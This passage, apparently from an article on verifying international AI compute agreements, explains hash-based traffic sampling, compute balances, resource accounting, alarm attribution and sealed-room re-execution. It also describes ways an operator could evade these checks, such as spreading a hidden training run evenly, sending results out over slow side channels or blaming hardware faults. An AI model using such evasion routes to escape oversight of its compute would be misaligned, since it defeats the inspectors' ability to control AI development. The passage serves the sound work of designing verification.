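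Cankaya therefore wants evidence that can identify every forward pass. Devices on the data centre's network cables would hash all traffic entering or leaving a group of servers. The inspector would receive only the hashes, while the operator would keep the traffic or a way to reproduce it. Later, the inspector would pick hashes at random, and the operator would have to produce the matching data for a check in a sealed facility.

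Sampling can be much more sensitive than a balance. If the operator of the example site records its hidden run of 10²⁵ FLOP as ordinary declared work, about 3.2% of the site's chip-hours have false records. An inspector who samples in proportion to chip-hours and recognises every false record checked needs 92 checks for a 95% chance of finding at least one. In Cankaya's table, 3,000 checks without a failure give 95% confidence that no more than 0.1% of the records are false. At the example site, 0.1% of the chip-hours would yield 3.1 × 10²³ FLOP, about a thirtieth of what the balance can reliably detect with σ at 1%. The number of checks needed to detect a given percentage of false records stays the same however large the site is.

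This advantage depends on the hidden work leaving a record to sample. An operator could do extra work on the monitored chips and try to send the results out another way, such as by radio or through the power lines. Cankaya considers it realistic to limit such channels to less than a kilobit per second. At one kilobit per second, sending out Llama 3.1 405B's 810 gigabytes of weights would take about 205 years, but the channel could still carry about 125 characters of text a second. A hidden model that runs inside the data centre and sends out only short answers might therefore get past the network devices.

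The inspector can use totals to limit how much work could go unrecorded. The chip count alone is enough to show that the example site can perform at most 7.8 × 10²⁶ 16-bit operations in 90 days. A run of 10²⁷ operations would take at least 116 days, even if every declaration were false. The inspector can lower the limit by measuring idle time and verifying the declared work. The limit applies whatever the hidden work is for, so the inspector does not need to anticipate the kind of violation.

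Cankaya's design also uses totals, in a supporting check called *resource accounting*. The inspector would estimate how much of the servers' memory, data bandwidth and computing capacity the recorded work should have used, and compare this with what the servers produced, such as tokens generated or training updates calculated. If the recorded work should have left the chips half idle but they were busy all the time, something is missing from the records. Because this balance covers more than one quantity, an operator would have to falsify all of them consistently.

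The detailed records could also help with the efficiency gap. Re-running a workload exactly can reveal how the operator grouped its requests, divided the work among chips and ordered its calculations. An inspector could then calculate how many chip-hours the work should have taken instead of assuming an MFU, but would still have to rule out that the operator had deliberately used a slow method. Resource accounting is the least developed part of the design, since Cankaya cites no published work on it and is waiting for others to publish theirs.

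Whether an inspector needs totals or detailed records depends on the rule. Barnett describes an agreement that bans training above a compute threshold but permits inference on existing models, as long as none of them is catastrophically dangerous. For that agreement, a total is close to what the inspector needs. Baker and colleagues likewise point out that verifying a ban on certain kinds of development does not require checking every other use of the chips. It can be enough to verify how much compute went to development and then examine that part closely. A ban on certain *uses* of permitted models requires detailed records like Cankaya's.

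The two methods also differ in the workloads they handle best. Network devices suit inference, where a few hundred chips can work as a closed group and exchange only modest amounts of data with the outside. They are harder to use for training, which spreads over far more chips, so the inspector has to monitor either a much larger group or the extremely fast connections inside it. A large training run is the easiest case for a balance.

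### Resolving an alarm

An alarm from either method needs an explanation. In the game, about six alarms in ten are false with σ at 5%, and more than one in three are false even with σ at 1%. A mismatch may come from cheating, a hardware fault or an error in the inspector's software, and the inspector can't tell which from the mismatch alone. Cankaya calls this the attribution problem. If the parties treat every mismatch as a violation, the agreement will not last, but if they routinely blame faults, an operator can cheat and blame a fault. Cankaya cites the overconfident intelligence about Iraq's weapons as a warning.

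Suppose σ is 1% at the example site and the balance leaves 7 million chip-hours unexplained, about twice the threshold for α = 5%. The inspector could begin with questions that the operator can answer without revealing code. Baker and colleagues recommend a standing commission of experts for such questions, as in earlier arms control treaties. The operator might attribute the gap to failed chips, restarts or scientific work that it forgot to declare, and the inspector could check some of this against maintenance records.

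The inspector could then divide the site into 100 groups of 1,000 chips and calculate a balance for each. If a hidden run had filled three groups, hardly any of their hours would be explained. If the software were just slower than the inspector assumed, every group doing similar work should have a gap of a few percent. However, an operator that expected this step could spread its hidden run evenly across the groups, so a uniform gap does not rule out a hidden run.

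For groups that declared only inference, the inspector could also check stored power readings for the rhythm of synchronised training. But Kimpson and colleagues tested this only on simulated readings for a whole facility, and training on 3% of the chips might be much harder to notice. This check is also of little use for groups that declared training, because their readings should show the rhythm anyway.

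If the gap remains, the inspector has to examine the work itself. In Cankaya's design, this happens inside the operator's own building, on at least three sets of computers with no connection to the outside. The operator trusts one set, the inspector another and a third party the last. The check has four steps:

1. The inspector sends in the hashes it wants to check over a one-way link.
2. The operator supplies the matching data, and each set of computers confirms that the data fit the hashes.
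3. Each set re-runs the work. The chips that do the calculation never learn what result the operator claimed, so they cannot simply copy it.
4. The computers compare their verdicts and release one only if they agree. Both parties see everything that leaves the room.

If the work passes, the inspector learns only which hashes passed. If it fails, the verdict can identify the suspicious hashes without revealing their contents. An operator that cannot produce data to match a hash fails the test. If the data match but re-running the computation gives a different result, the parties investigate, since the cause could be a false declaration or a technical fault. If the sets of computers disagree, nothing leaves the room and the parties must investigate the disagreement. The inspector's computers could be programmed to leak information one bit at a time by causing such disagreements, so the parties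 would agree in advance on how many to tolerate.

Cryptography may eventually replace the sealed room. A *zero-knowledge proof* shows that a calculation is correct without revealing its private inputs. Cankaya cites zkLLM, a system that took 803 seconds on one A100 to prove that a model with 13 billion parameters had processed 2,048 tokens correctly. At that speed, 92 proofs would take about 20 hours. But leading models are much larger, and such proofs use whole-number arithmetic that does not exactly reproduce the rounding on AI chips. The standard versions also require the operator to publish the model's architecture, which may be a trade secret.

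Resolving some alarms will take more than a yes-or-no answer. Baker and colleagues suggest gradually increasing the amount of output permitted. Even a few kilobytes could reveal an algorithm or a little training data, but copying a large model or a full dataset could take terabytes. People could also join the investigation in stages, starting with employees of the operator who already know the code. The inspector would read the code itself only in the last stage, and doing so would give up confidentiality.

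Cankaya wants the parties to test the system beforehand, learn what typical false alarms look like, and agree on a series of steps that always ends in a finding of either technical error or malice. The draft does not specify the steps.

Confidentiality also affects how often the inspector has to raise an alarm. If an investigation exposes trade secrets, an honest operator loses more from a false alarm, which makes honesty less attractive relative to a hidden run. The inspector then has to raise more alarms to make hidden runs riskier. At the example site with σ at 5%, tripling the operator's loss from a false alarm, from h = 0.2 to h = 0.6, raises α from 28% to 35% and the probability of a hidden run from 25% to 28%.
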